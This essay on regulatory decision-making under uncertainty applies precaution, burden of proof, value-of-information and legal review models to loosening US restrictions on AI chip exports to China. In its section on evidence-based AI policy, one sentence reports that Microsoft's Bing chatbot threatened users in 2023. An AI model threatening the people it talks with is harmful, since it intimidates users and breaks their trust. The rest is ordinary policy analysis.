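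A regulator could also let the reward grow with the evidence. Bates and colleagues propose capping a company's profit at the trial's cost times a score that averages no more than 1 for products that don't work. If a trial costs 10 and its result is eight times as likely for a product that works as for one that doesn't, the company may earn up to 80. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to trials that change as results come in, with the regulator deciding how widely the company may sell.

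The cost of applying has to rise with the number of claims tested. If a company pays 10 once to test two claims, each worth 200 with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, it expects to earn 20 and will apply even if both claims are false. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude that regulators should tighten the test to the extent that the cost doesn't rise with the number of claims. In this case, that means lowering the chance of passing by luck to 2.5 percent for each claim.

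By this standard, applying for a chip licence takes very little effort. The extra paperwork takes about 17 minutes per application, according to the estimate in the preamble to the January rule. Independent testing adds to the cost, but the laboratory confirms what the chip can do, and the result is the same whether the buyer is a retailer or a front for the army. The testing therefore doesn't meet the requirement of Tetenov's rule, which relies on a test that harmful products are more likely to fail.

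It also relies on an applicant who knows more than the regulator. A seller may well know more about its customers. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Jon Finer, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the rule would depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their own customers. Sellers could reasonably pay for independent checks on what those buyers say. But Nvidia probably doesn't know how much an additional H200 improves a Chinese model, and charging it for a licence wouldn't produce that evidence. If the government wants it, the government will have to pay for the research itself.

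## Should one side carry the burden of proof?

Research may leave a question open, whoever pays for it. The burden of proof determines which side then loses. Suppose again that officials can narrow p only to a range from 0.05 to 0.4, and that the break-even probability is 0.2. If the seller carries the burden, it must show that the whole range is below 0.2. It can't, so the restriction stays. If the government carries the burden, officials must show that the whole range is above 0.2. They can't, so the sale goes ahead. With a range from 0.05 to 0.15, the sale would go ahead under either rule.

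The burden of proof therefore matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it is in the chip decision. Until January 2026, the presumption that officials would refuse a licence put the burden on sellers. Under case-by-case review, it is less clear who has to prove what.

A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, and people arguing about precaution often confuse the two. A seller would find it hard to show that p is below 0.2 and impossible to show that p is zero.

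### Precaution and innovation, weak and strong

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) arranges more than 20 definitions of the precautionary principle by strength. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This rejects uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, much as Tokson does for AI, but doesn't assign the burden of proof to either side.

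The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The Wingspread Statement, signed in 1998 by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, takes this position and omits the Rio Declaration's references to cost and to serious or irreversible damage. A still stronger version, from an environmental campaigner's testimony to the US Senate in 2002, would forbid a risky activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, read literally, this requires more certainty than a criminal conviction does.

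Few things could meet a standard that requires proof of safety. When Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms* for the European Environment Agency in 2013, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for those probably not carcinogenic to humans. Sometimes the only way to get the proof is to carry out the activity. The philosopher Martin Peterson opens *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007) with a London drug trial in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill. Requiring proof of safety would have prevented that trial, but also every other first trial of a drug in humans.

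European industrial companies began promoting an innovation principle in 2013. They ask EU institutions to fully assess and address the effect of any proposed rule on innovation. Critics suspect that the principle is meant to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto reads its weak form more charitably, as a request to count the benefits that a restriction would prevent. The strong form puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think-tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", would allow new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

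### Does the strong form forbid every option?

Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because they forbid any step that creates a risk of harm, and every available step creates one, including the precaution itself.

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, shows the difficulty of demanding proof of harmlessness. Kaivanto describes how manufacturers replaced CFCs with compounds that damage the ozone layer far less or not at all. But some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and they contributed to global warming. Some also cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. A regulator who allowed only options proven harmless would have had to reject CFCs, their substitutes and going without refrigeration.

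The same thing happens with chips. If a seller has to prove that H200s won't strengthen the Chinese military, a supporter of sales can demand proof that withholding them won't make a war over Taiwan more likely. Nobody can supply either proof. The strong form seems to give an answer only because people apply it to the danger they already have in mind.

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that a careless version of the principle has this problem, but argues that a well-built version avoids it. He says it must specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it is enough, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency requires the government to choose the least costly of the consistent precautions.

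Suppose officials decide to act against any policy that could credibly lead to mass deaths. Both selling chips and withholding them fail the consistency test under this standard, so officials have to ask for more evidence. If they require a probability of at least 5 percent, and estimate the danger at 10 percent from selling chips and 1 percent from withholding them, the principle recommends restricting sales and doesn't also forbid it. If renting out access to chips would reduce the danger just as much at a lower cost, the efficiency test favours rentals over a ban.

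Applying the same 5 percent threshold to both dangers answers the charge that the precautionary principle must forbid everything, but it gives up the demand for proof of safety. The dispute then shifts to whether 5 percent is the right threshold. At 0.5 percent the principle would again forbid both options, and at 20 percent it would recommend no precaution. To be consistent, officials must apply one standard to both dangers, but choosing it still requires them to weigh the harm from each kind of error.

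### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tries to prove that the trouble goes deeper. He proposes conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet and shows that the precautionary principle can't be combined with them when a choice may have a fatal outcome. His first theorem involves four conditions:

- **Precaution:** if one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, the chooser should prefer the other act.
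- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state, the chooser should not prefer the other.
- **Trade-offs:** if a change makes a worse non-fatal outcome more likely and a better one less likely, some reduction in the likelihood of the fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Ordering:** the chooser can rank the acts, and the rankings don't run in circles.

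Suppose a bold policy has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise makes a country rich, while a cautious policy leaves it moderately well off. Under the trade-off condition, there is some lower chance of catastrophe, say 0.6 percent, at which the cautious policy is exactly as good as the bold one. But under the precaution condition, the cautious policy is then better because its chance of catastrophe is lower, so the two conditions contradict each other.

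Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that three of the theorem's premises require the chooser to know every possible state of the world, when people often invoke precaution because they lack that knowledge. Peterson replied, but Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* later extended Peterson's results to choices without agreed probabilities and choices between values that have no common measure. The extension makes it harder to reject the theorem by citing ignorance, although lacking probabilities is different from lacking a complete list of states.

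A defender can also reject one of the conditions, as *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out. The obvious one to reject is the condition about trade-offs, since someone who ranks avoiding catastrophe above everything else will deny that wealth can ever make up for a higher chance of it. For that person, the theorem only describes their view. Ahteensuu (2007) considers three kinds of argument against the principle and concludes that the burden of proof in that debate seems to stay with those who reject it.

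The theorem also does little to undermine the Rio version. Principle 15 doesn't require minimising the chance of catastrophe above all else, and its reference to cost-effective measures presupposes trade-offs. Peterson says his theorems don't make the precautionary principle irrelevant.

### The continuity axiom

Peterson's trade-off condition is closely related to the continuity axiom, an assumption of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, if outcome A is better than B and B is better than Z, then some gamble between A and Z, with a chance of each, is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

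In the original payoff table, A is the 20 from selling harmless chips, B is the 0 from keeping the restriction, and Z is the −80 from selling harmful chips. The break-even probability of Z is 0.2, which makes the gamble as good as B, since 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0. Anyone whose break-even probability is strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies the axiom for these outcomes.

Someone who would never accept any chance of the worst outcome, however small, in exchange for the best one violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Kaivanto attributes such refusals to protected values, which people will not trade for any amount of something else. He gives the example of a person who thinks no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species. In the formula C/(C + L), this person treats L, the loss from failing to restrict something harmful, as infinite, so the break-even probability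 is zero. An absolute commitment to innovation instead makes C, the cost of an unnecessary restriction, infinite, and the break-even probability is one. If both are infinite, as they are for a person who treats both an AI catastrophe and a war over Taiwan as infinitely bad, the formula has no answer.

Kaivanto argues that the strong principles therefore give incompatible advice, while the weak ones can be part of the same calculation. To show how, he uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding when a noisy measurement is high enough to act on. Suppose a study of chips produces a score that averages 0 if the chips are harmless and d′ if they are harmful, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger d′ means that the study distinguishes the two states better. In the report's notation, the regulator minimises the expected cost of errors by restricting sales if the score is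 above

d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)C / (pL)].

With C = 20 and L = 80, the cut-offs for two officials who start from different values of p are as follows.

| Official's starting value of p | Cut-off for an informative study (d′ = 1) | Cut-off for a nearly useless one (d′ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **0.15** | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| **0.3** | −0.04 | −5.3 |

If the study is informative, its result can change both officials' minds. They will both restrict sales after a score of 1.5 and allow them after a score of −0.5. If the study is nearly useless, the first official will restrict sales less than once in 3,000 studies and the second will do so almost every time, so neither has any reason to wait for the result.

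Kaivanto identifies the second official's position with weak precaution and the first official's with the weak innovation principle. In both cases the regulator acts without waiting for certainty, because one error has a higher expected cost than the other and the available science can't change the answer. Between these positions, where the science could change the answer, he recommends waiting and monitoring. The model also gives an explanation of polarisation. When people stop trusting the science, d′ falls to zero for them, and even a small disagreement about costs or probabilities sends them to opposite extremes.

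His argument that the weak principles are compatible is convincing, but mostly because they now add little to the break-even rule. He describes precaution as a way to correct a mismatch between scientists, who use a fixed 5 percent significance level, and policymakers, who have to weigh costs. He says nobody would need this correction if everyone reported probabilities and weighed them against costs.

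The weak principles also don't cover the burden of proof, so showing that they agree doesn't settle who should carry it. A burden of proof doesn't by itself violate continuity. A rule requiring the seller to show that p is below 0.1 allows trade-offs, because it treats mistaken loosening as nine times as bad as mistaken restriction. The rule is a mistake only if L is really four times C, in which case the right threshold is 0.2 and the stricter rule counts the same cost twice.

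Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will contest every number in the model. He also doubts that it can guide regulators of general-purpose AI models, whose uses are so varied that nobody can list the losses from each error. The same problem applies to advanced chips, which can train AI models for almost any purpose.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The same argument about the burden of proof appears in AI regulation under the name "evidence-based policy". In 2024, Martin Casado of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year.

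Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more qualified position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies but not for every policy. They proposed researching the marginal risk of each danger, listing possible risks and interventions, and then planning which policies to adopt under which conditions. They also called for incident reporting and wanted policymakers to look into transparency requirements.

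Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Lawyers advise engineers not to write down dangers that an opposing attorney could later use in court. A company may be better off not looking for harms that the government would otherwise have to prove.

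Existing evidence can also mislead. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention, and a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. Casper and his co-authors cite the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had a 10 percent chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 39 percent of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence of safety.

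Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process requirement. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

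Casper and his co-authors therefore disagree with Bommasani and his co-authors less than the title suggests. Both groups would require more evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule. Casper's group mainly objects that the proposed research milestones are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, so opponents of regulation could ask for more research indefinitely. This criticism seems fair, since existing catalogues of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before it was published.

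They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics and report that five of the 17 authors had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The article later said that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Policymakers should know about such interests, but the interests don't make the argument wrong. An industry will ask for more evidence regardless of whether its product is safe, so officials can infer little about the product's safety from the request.

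Casper and his co-authors say less about the drawbacks of process rules. They call the cost of registering a model that didn't need it practically negligible, which is plausible for a form but less so for a full outside assessment. A company may also get good at producing the required documents without finding out much about how dangerous its model is.

In the chip case, a seller can ask the government to show what marginal harm an additional H200 causes, and the government can ask the seller to show that it causes none. Neither can measure this, so whichever side carries the burden of proof loses. Distinguishing process rules from substantive ones is more useful than assigning the burden to one side. A requirement to report where chips go is a process rule, and ignorance about marginal compute is a reason to keep it. A ban is substantive, so that ignorance supports it much less, and its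 defenders have to rely on the size of the possible harm or the difficulty of recalling chips.

### Counting false alarms

If governments often restricted harmless things, that would be a reason to put the burden of proof on regulators. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this happens. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think-tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms in health and the environment, most of them from a few critics' books and lists.

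A case qualified only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk didn't exist. The four that qualified were the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The harm was mainly economic, although the swine flu measures also caused some deaths.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but it had damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States. The evidence on another third, including mobile phones, was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, and measures that reduced one risk but increased another.

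The review is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88, or about 5 percent, of precautionary restrictions are mistakes, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms rather than a sample of restrictions. A product that a company abandoned because of a rule might never appear on anyone's list.

The count also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Hansen and Tickner classify unsettled cases as "not a false positive", which puts the burden on whoever alleges a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases proved to be false alarms, the share would rise to about 38 percent, so even for this list, the true share could be anywhere between 5 and 38 percent. A restriction on a real but minor risk doesn't count as a false positive either, however much it costs.

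Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But the ignored warnings come mainly from the European Environment Agency's own collections of case studies, which set out to find them. Comparing two lists compiled for different purposes can't show which error is more common. The agency was not a neutral publisher, either. Its *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter in the same volume as Hansen and Tickner's, attributes strong opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests worried about short-term costs.

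### Deaths from a precaution

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating. Fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that people then used less energy and that more of them died during very cold weather.

They compared these deaths with those from the accident. No death had yet been directly attributed to radiation, though projections put the eventual total at 130. The evacuation had led to an estimated 1,232 deaths. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, Neidell and colleagues wrote that if their estimates held for the whole country, the higher prices had probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident had.

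The study shows that a precaution can kill people, and that the deaths can be very hard to detect. A doctor can't tell which winter deaths cheaper electricity would have prevented, so those deaths appear only in a statistical comparison. The estimate covers only the effect of prices, so it leaves out any deaths from burning more fossil fuel.

But the comparison with Fukushima doesn't show that closing the plants was a mistake. The closures were meant to prevent another accident, so the right comparison is with the deaths that people could have expected if the plants had kept running.

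As a rough calculation, suppose the closures caused 1,362 deaths in four years, equal to the 130 projected radiation deaths plus the 1,232 from the evacuation. If another accident would have killed the same number, the closures would have prevented as many deaths as they caused only if that accident was certain to happen within the four years. If a worse accident near a large city would have killed 100,000 people, a probability of about 1.4 percent would have been enough. The study provides a good estimate of the deaths from closing the plants, but a government would also need to estimate the deaths from an accident and the probability of one.

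The evacuation deaths are also hard to classify. Neidell and his co-authors count them as part of the accident, but the evacuation was itself a precaution. Counting them as deaths from precaution would make precaution look much deadlier, although more people might have died from radiation without an evacuation.

The journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), dropped the warning about the precautionary principle from its title. The new title suits the evidence better. A single closure, which the researchers studied because it was likely to have done great harm, can't show how often precaution does more harm than good. To estimate that, someone would have to list every restriction a government adopted in a given year, decide in advance what would count as a mistake, and track the effects of every restriction for decades, including the deaths and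 missing products that nobody complained about.

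## What should a review before loosening contain?

A burden of proof settles who loses when the evidence runs out, but it doesn't make anyone write the evidence down. One proposal is that officials should publish a costed review before they loosen a restriction. It would contain five items:

- the disputed quantity and the range of defensible estimates
- the cost of each error
- who would pay for each error
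- which effects the government could undo
- what finding would lead it to restore the restriction.

### How each item could change the decision

Suppose p, the probability that marginal compute matters, is 0.15 in the two-period example. Loosening then has an expected value of 20 − 15 = 5, so a government that considered only this value would loosen.

The range could show that more research is worthwhile. Perhaps 0.15 is the average of estimates from two methods that seem equally good, one giving 0.05 and the other 0.25. A few weeks' work might show which method is right. The government would then loosen if the answer was 0.05, for a gain of 15, and keep the restriction if it was 0.25. The average gain would be 7.5, compared with 5 for loosening at once. An official who sees only the single figure has no reason to ask for this work.

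Costs are easier to correct than probabilities. Suppose the whole benefit of loosening comes from the seller's sales, and the seller could sell two-fifths of the chips to other customers at the same price. The real benefit is then 12 rather than 20, and loosening is worth 12 − 15 = −3.

The original total of 5 combines the seller's gain of 15 with the public's loss of 10. An official who gives the public's loss more than 1.5 times the weight of the seller's gain will keep the restriction. The fourth item could lead officials to a different policy, since renting out the chips was worth 11 in the earlier example and selling them only 5.

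That figure of 11 assumes that the government would end the rentals after bad news. If it never did, renting would be worth no more than selling. If it ended them with probability r, renting would be worth 5 + 6r. Waiting for a period is worth 8.5, so renting now is better only if officials are at least 58 percent likely to act on what they learn. Naming the finding in advance should make them more likely to act, because anyone who ignores it has to explain why.

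The finding has to be observable, which rules out marginal compute itself. Officials could, for example, use an audit that traces rented computing time to the Chinese military. But such an audit would miss other dangers, and publishing the trigger would show customers what to hide.

### Claims from interested parties

Much of the information in such a review would come from people who want a particular answer. A chip seller might tell officials that its Chinese customers are about to switch to Huawei, and tell investors that demand in China is as strong as ever. The seller would find it harder to maintain both claims if both were public. Rival companies, academics and short sellers also have reasons to check published figures without officials paying them.

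Secrecy limits this benefit, because the best evidence about a foreign military may be intelligence that the government can't reveal. Officials could publish the range and show the evidence to a congressional committee, but outsiders would have to take the range on trust.

### The unilateralist's curse

A review can also slow down the most optimistic person in a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, it still happens as soon as one member wrongly thinks otherwise. With N members who each have an independent probability e of making that mistake, the probability that someone takes the step is

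1 − (1 − e)^N.

Suppose five companies have each trained a model whose weights would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging them safe. The probability that at least one company publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released about two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

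The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If five agencies must all approve a harmless loosening, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, at least one will block it 41 percent of the time. Requiring every department to sign a review would therefore replace the risk that one mistaken department loosens a restriction with the risk that one mistaken department keeps it in place. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act, which guards against both errors. With five voters and a 10 percent error rate, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

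That result depends on the voters making independent mistakes. If all five rely on the same published review, an error in it will make them all wrong, and voting will not lower the error rate below 10 percent. A shared review should therefore include the underlying data and the rival methods, so that people can make their own estimates before they vote.

People who can't confer can still allow for the curse by acting only when the step looks clearly good. In one of the paper's models, the value of the step and the error in each person's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If two people could take the step, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a similar point, that the curse isn't a flaw in collective action for every kind of agent. But to allow for the curse, people have to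 know roughly how many others could act and be honest with themselves about their fallibility.

Scientists have sometimes done better by pausing research to discuss its safety. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. This is close to a review before loosening, though the researchers imposed the restriction on themselves and decided within months.

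*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much deference, and quotes the original paper's admission that it may not. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a fairer vote might include the people affected, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg. The objection is strongest for steps like leaks that expose an authority's mistakes. It is much weaker for a company that publishes dangerous model weights, because the benefits of past dissent don't make publication easier to undo.

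The unilateralist's curse adds little to the case for reviewing H200 sales, because the US government alone decides whether to license them. It matters more where several governments each control part of a supply chain and any one of them can make the others' restrictions useless.

### What a review can be worth

Suppose a review could reveal immediately and with certainty whether marginal compute matters. At p = 0.15, the government would loosen in the 85 percent of cases where the chips are harmless and keep the restriction in the rest. The expected value is 0.85 × 20 = 17, compared with 5 for loosening without a review. The difference, 12, is the most that any review of the question can be worth. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information.

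| p | Best choice without a review | Value without a review | Value with an immediate, perfect answer | Most the review can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | Loosen | 19 | 19.8 | 0.8 |
| **0.05** | Loosen | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| **0.15** | Loosen | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| **0.2** | Either | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **0.5** | Keep | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **0.9** | Keep | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the expected loss from the better of the two choices, so it is highest at the break-even probability, where officials are least sure which to choose. A government that reviewed every restriction in the same depth would waste most of its effort on cases it could already decide.

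A review is worth less the longer it takes. If a perfect review takes t periods, the government has 2 − t periods left to sell harmless chips, and the expected value falls to 0.85 × 10 × (2 − t) = 17 − 8.5t. If the review takes more than about 1.4 periods, this is less than the 5 from loosening at the start.

A quick review of chip exports can be worthwhile even if it probably won't settle the question. Suppose a review takes a tenth of a period, and the government loosens slightly late if the question remains unsettled. The review is worthwhile if it has at least about an 8 percent chance of settling the question. A review that takes a whole period needs the 59 percent chance calculated earlier.

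The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting to learn mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. The OECD found too few studies to know whether that result is typical. If it is, a review of chip exports might do more good by correcting the figures for lost sales and security costs than by narrowing the range of estimates for p.

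### What existing laws require

American courts ask for something like a review when an agency repeals a rule. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. It expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The department's safety agency concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

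The dispute over automatic seatbelts was about how much they would increase seatbelt use. According to the appeals court, the rule would justify its cost if use rose by at least 13 percentage points. The agency said it couldn't reliably predict even a five-point increase. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual belts, but many of those drivers had chosen automatic belts, and their cars wouldn't start unless the belts were fastened.

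The US Supreme Court accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because of serious uncertainty, if the record supports doing so and the agency explains its reasoning. Just citing "substantial uncertainty" wasn't enough. An agency should generally also explain why it didn't look for more evidence before repealing the rule. All nine justices faulted the agency in this case for never considering a requirement for airbags alone, although four thought it had adequately explained its doubts about detachable seat belts.

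The record also showed that the rule was weak because the agency had allowed detachable belts at a manufacturer's request, after assurances that they would be just as safe. The agency later gave the companies' plans to use those belts as its reason for repealing the whole rule.

The ruling required only a better explanation, so the agency could have repealed the rule again. Instead, according to a later US Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation adopted a new requirement for automatic protection, phased in over four years from September 1986. The forced review may have contributed to this result, but so may a new Secretary and changes in the car market.

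The US Supreme Court's *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) limits how much agencies have to explain when they change policy. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on swearing, so that even one expletive in a broadcast could break the rules. Five of the nine justices held that an agency must acknowledge a change and give good reasons for it, but needn't prove that the new reasons are better than the old. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. For chips, a fuller explanation could be required for a loosening that contradicts earlier findings about military use, or for a sudden ban on sales that companies had planned around.

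The majority also refused to insist on "the unobtainable", since nobody could run a controlled study that exposed some children to swearing for years. Marginal compute is also hard to measure, so a sensible review wouldn't demand an exact figure for it. It would include where licensed chips end up, because officials can find that out. However, neither ruling gives outsiders much power over chip rules, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from this kind of judicial review.

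Other laws make it harder to loosen a restriction than to tighten it. Since 1987, the anti-backsliding provisions of the US Clean Water Act have generally barred regulators from renewing a factory's discharge permit with weaker limits. One exception covers new information that would have justified a weaker limit in the first place. Under an equivalent rule for chips, officials who wanted to loosen a restriction would need information they didn't have when they imposed it. That would prevent casual repeals, but it would also protect restrictions based on a guess that nobody could later prove wrong.

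Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government may restrict trade provisionally when the science is insufficient, based on the information it has. It must then seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had done neither for a rule that made exporters test pest treatments on each variety of fruit separately. The agreement is a better model for chips than a rule that applies only to loosening, because it obliges the government to do the research that justifies waiting.

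The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The 30-day deadline is soon enough to embarrass a company that has weakened its safeguards, but it could be too late to stop the company from releasing model weights. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final version does not.

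The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the opposite asymmetry. Under its backfit rule, it generally can't impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless an analysis shows that the change would substantially increase safety or security and that the increase justifies the cost. The commission can skip the analysis if a plant needs the change to be adequately safe or to comply with existing rules.

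| Legal model | What needs a justification | What the justification must contain | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US administrative law** | Any change to a federal rule | Good reasons, and more if facts or reliance are at stake | With the change |
| **Clean Water Act** | Loosening a permit | A listed exception, such as new information | Before the change |
| **WTO health measures** | Keeping a provisional restriction | A search for evidence and a review | Within a reasonable time |
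| **California's AI law** | Any material change to a safety framework | The company's published reasons | Up to 30 days after the change |
| **Nuclear backfit rule** | Tightening rules for an existing plant | A substantial gain that justifies its cost | Before the change |

None of these laws requires all five items. The backfit rule comes closest on costs, but it applies when a regulator wants to tighten.

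### Would reviews protect bad rules?

If officials have to review every loosening but can tighten whenever they like, mistaken restrictions will pile up, even though each delay in repealing one might be reasonable on its own. A government that adopts ten mistaken restrictions a year but has the staff to review and repeal only four will have 60 more of them after a decade.

People also tend to favour whatever is already in place. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent interruptions. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred the combination it already had, and fewer than 6 percent preferred the other group's.

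Their test for this bias is to ask anyone who opposes a change whether a change in the opposite direction would be better. If both seem worse, that person should explain why the present setting is better than those on either side. For example, the January 2026 rule caps a seller's shipments of a chip to China at half its American sales. An official who opposes raising the cap to 60 percent should say whether 40 percent would be an improvement. Many supporters of chip controls would say yes and pass the test easily, but someone who defends exactly 50 percent would have to explain why both 40 and 60 are worse.

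Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to oppose both changes. The disruption of switching may outweigh the benefit, which may be why the United States has not adopted the metric system. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain. In the chip case, the prospect of learning can be a third reason. At p = 0.15, waiting a period is worth 8.5, loosening now 5 and a permanent ban 0, so an official can reasonably oppose both alternatives. But the official fails the test if nobody is doing the research.

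In their Double Reversal Test, an outside event changes the current setting. For example, a fire at a Chinese factory might remove a tenth of China's computing power. An official who thinks today's amount is right should want to rent China enough chips to make up the loss, and to end the rentals when the factory reopens. Someone who would start the rentals but not end them has accepted that China could safely have more computing power than it does today. The example has to involve rentals because an official might leave sold chips in China only because nobody could take them back.

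The test therefore allows stricter reviews for loosening than for tightening, provided there is a good reason for the difference. Chip sales meet this condition because chips are hard to recall once sold. That reason doesn't apply to a labelling rule that officials could reinstate next month.

### Deadlines, expiry dates and reversible steps

A deadline limits how long a restriction can stay in place because nobody has finished the review. If the restriction remains after officials miss the deadline, its supporters gain by delaying the review, but if it lapses, a seller that holds some of the evidence gains by withholding it. One solution is to pause the countdown whenever a company fails to answer a question, and otherwise let the loosening go ahead when the deadline passes.

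A restriction with an expiry date ends unless the government renews it, even if nobody proposes a change. The proposed AI Overwatch Act instead sets a minimum of 18 months for its ban on sales of more advanced chips, which guarantees that the ban will last that long but doesn't require anyone to reconsider it. Expiry is risky, though, because if Congress is deadlocked when a ban ends, companies can ship chips that a later vote can't recover. A safer version would allow rentals when the ban expires but still require a decision before sales.

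Officials could also base the amount of review on how hard a step would be to undo. Renting out the chips was worth 11 without a review, and a review that gave a perfect answer would raise that to 17. A review of rentals can therefore be worth at most 6, half the maximum for sales. A small trial that officials can end within days may need only a public notice and a named person responsible for stopping it.

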